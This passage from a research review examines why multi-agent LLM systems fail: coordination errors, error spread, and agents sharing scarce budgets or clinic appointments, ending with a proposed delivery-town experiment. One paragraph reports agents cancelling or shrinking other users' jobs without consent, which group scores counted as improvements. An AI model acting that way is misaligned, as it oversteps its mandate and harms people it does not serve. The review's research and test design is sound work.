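Many developers now build systems from several language-model agents, each with its own instructions. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces (full records of single runs) from seven popular frameworks for building such systems. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, which involved programming, mathematics and general jobs for AI agents. Most runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are out of date, though newer systems may still fail in the same ways.

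Six experts read 150 traces without a list of causes to look for, and the team sorted what they found into 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Adding up the published percentages gives each category's share:

- System design accounts for about 44% of the failures. Agents repeated steps they had finished, for instance, or didn't recognise that the task was complete.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%. In one run, an agent had the correct format for a username but didn't pass it on, so the supervising agent kept failing to log in.
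- Poor checking accounts for about 24%. One system approved a chess program because the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess.

Three annotators tested these definitions on 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect agreement. In the final rounds it reached 0.88.

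A language model then labelled the whole collection. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so two annotators would agree about 74% of the time by chance. The model also missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, so the counts for the rarer kinds are rough. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports worse results when models labelled whole debates without a more structured procedure, especially for the finer categories.

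Some of these failures may have little to do with interaction. The most common failure listed under misalignment between agents, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Every trace also comes from a group of agents, so the collection can't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided.

The researchers showed that a system's arrangement affects its success rate. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, giving the "chief executive" agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same underlying model. Adding a check of the program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%.

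Developers also report coordination failures. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 issues that concerned multi-agent problems, selected from 22,848 closed issues in 21 projects. The most common type involved orchestration and execution, and the most frequent causes were problems with workflow, tools and memory. In one example, a manager agent sent structured data to a program that accepted only text, a mismatch similar to the one between Spark and HDFS over file sizes.

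The 944 issues are a poor guide to how common such problems are. Two of the researchers judged that 102 of the 500 issues in a random trial sample, about 20%, concerned multi-agent problems. The final set is only 4% of the total, so the selection must have been much stricter. Issue lists, like outage reports, are also unlikely to record harm to outsiders.

### One agent compared with several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, included the single agent that Cemri and colleagues' collection lacks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget for each arrangement. The arrangements were:

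- a single agent
- independent agents whose answers the system simply joined together
- agents that debated with one another
- agents under a central coordinator
- agents under a coordinator who could also contact one another.

The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centrally coordinated group 63.1%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the coordinated group 28.2% and the independent agents 17.0%.

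Unlike crafting a wall in Minecraft, financial analysis divides naturally among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The coordinated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though all of them could already see the inventory. The group also used much of its budget on messages.

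Across all six task sets, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the coordinated group 46.3% and the independent agents 37.0%. The coordinated group took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for the single agent. Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, fewer tasks will benefit from extra agents as models improve.

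They also found a case where, as with the captions, a better component gave a worse result. In a web-search task, strong Anthropic models scored 0.42 under a weaker coordinator but 0.32 under a strong one. Models from OpenAI and Google did not benefit from a weaker coordinator, and the finding comes from a single task set, so it may not apply more widely.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent, while centrally coordinated agents amplified them by a factor of 4.4. They attribute the difference to the coordinator checking the other agents' work before combining it, whereas independent agents' mistakes go straight into the final answer.

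These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how mistakes compound during a run, so the 17-fold figure doesn't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. The number of failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger figures are also hard to interpret because the paper defines them as the extra work caused by coordination failures, but counts no such failures among the independent agents, which never communicated. It also uses one figure per arrangement for all six task sets, and error growth didn't significantly predict success once the analysis included the other measures. The ordering seems plausible, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

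*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures the spread more directly. Its experimenters planted an error in the first agent's instructions, then tracked the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In a chain of agents, the share rose in steps as each one passed its work to the next. An agent connected to several others has more chances to pick up the error. Suppose each neighbour that has adopted it passes it on with probability 0.3 (an invented figure). An agent with three such neighbours then adopts it with probability

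1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

Checks between stages can stop this, but only if they examine the evidence. In a forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. Stronger models may not solve this problem. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. One suggested explanation is that stronger models argue more persuasively for wrong answers.

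A spreading error usually begins with a component's mistake, so it isn't a pure consequence gap like the charging example, where every service produced the correct output for its own task.

### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) come closer to that situation in *Worse Together*. They gave each user a separate agent, made the users share a scarce resource, and compared the results with those of a single coordinator serving everyone. They tested five recent models in 77 scenarios, and chose requests that each model could handle individually.

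In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The experimenters scored the value of the finished work as a percentage of the value under the best possible plan. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, agents that could message one another scored 30%, and agents without messaging scored 7%. As the groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

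Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every group size. When the experimenters told the lead to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator. This suggests the main problem was that no agent was responsible for setting priorities for the shared budget.

The agents also harmed one another's users. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to a language model that judged the records. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an experimenter who looked only at the group's total would have counted them as improvements.

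The clinic setting comes closest to measuring harm to outsiders. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent could fit one in only by moving another patient's routine appointment. A run counted as a success for an urgent patient only if the urgent appointment met its deadline and the displaced patient got a new appointment. The displaced patients apparently had no agents of their own.

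With Opus 5, the coordinator succeeded in 84.3% of cases and the separate agents in 70.5%. When the separate agents failed, missing information usually wasn't the reason. In scenarios that scattered the facts about a patient across several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 agents failed to book. Like a charging planner that contains general knowledge of transformers, an agent could have the information without acting on it.

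Three extra instructions raised the separate agents' success to 95.3%: book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish booking before ending the call. This shows that a comparison of arrangements can depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. It doesn't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator with equally good instructions, because the experimenters gave these instructions to the groups.

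The clinic score also combines two of the three outcomes. It falls when the urgent patient misses the deadline, which is a failed task, and also when the displaced patient is left without an appointment, which is harm to somebody else. The researchers divided the work by user, whereas Drexler's services also divide it by function.

Paliskara and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that in simulated consulting and software firms, teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned, so a test of task success alone would favour the teams.

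### Hypotheses for a direct test

Several recent reports call for tests of whole systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that tests should use the system's actual configuration and run for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop, such as the charging peak that moves from night to night.

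*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, lists six ways a group of agents can fail. Four concern failed tasks or spreading errors: unreliable answers that cascade, messages that agents misread, agents that reinforce one another's mistakes, and agents with wrong assumptions about what others know. The fifth is that agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input. The sixth, which is closest to the consequence gap, is that agents that each pursue a reasonable objective may together produce a poor result, even inside one organisation.

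An experimenter could test the last two. If similar models are the problem, replacing half of them with a different model should make the agents' mistakes coincide less often. If conflicting objectives are the problem, that change should do little, and giving the agents a common objective should help more.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, identifies seven risk factors. The 2026 paper's own list of multi-agent risks includes harmful behaviour that no agent's designer intended and agents that work at cross-purposes. Collusion, which it lists separately, would need a different experiment.

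### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests each component's safety separately and then compares one agent with a set of narrow services on the same job, measuring harm to outsiders. Such an experiment could simulate a delivery company and the town it serves. One service would promise customers a delivery time, a second would assign parcels to vans, and a third would plan the route for one van at a time. In the simulated town, a side street next to a school would often be the fastest way through.

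Each service must first pass a test on its own, with ordinary fixed behaviour standing in for the other services. The route planner passes if its van obeys the traffic rules and adds little to the traffic. Testing a single route would not reveal that sixty vans taking the same side street at 8:45 would block the school crossing.

The experimenter then runs four arrangements, using the same model, tools and total computing budget for each:

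| Arrangement | Division of work | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does all three jobs | It receives everything |
| Narrow services | Each service does one job | Each receives only what its job needs |
| Informed services | Each service does one job | Each receives everything |
| Services with an assessor | As for narrow services, plus one that reports combined effects | Only the assessor receives everything |

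If the informed services cause less harm than the narrow ones, lack of information was at least part of the problem. If they cause just as much harm, the more likely problem is that no service has the task of using the information. The other arrangements can't distinguish between these explanations. Including the assessor tests Shah's suggestion that developers can add a service to look for side effects.

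The instructions shouldn't mention the school in any arrangement, since mentioning it would test only whether the agents follow instructions. The experimenter should also count blocked crossings from the simulation rather than from the agents' reports.

The results should record success and harm separately, because a company can avoid blocking streets by delivering nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 100 runs the single agent delivers on time in 60 and harms outsiders in 12 of those, while the narrow services deliver on time in 90 and harm outsiders in 27. The services cause harm in 15 more runs. If the single agent had delivered on time in 90 runs with the same rate of harm per success, it would have caused harm in 18. So 6 of the extra 15 come from the services succeeding more often, and 9 come from their higher rate of harm per success.

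To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 12% from 27%, the experimenter would need about 105 runs of each arrangement. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each, which is still practical in a simulation but not on real streets.

The experimenter's list of harms, like any specification, covers only what somebody thought of. One remedy is to save the full record of the simulated town and ask reviewers to search it for other damage, without telling them which arrangement produced it. Reviewers can't find effects that the simulation leaves out, such as noise if it models only traffic. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, so the experimenter might next run a few real vans and ask the residents what has changed.
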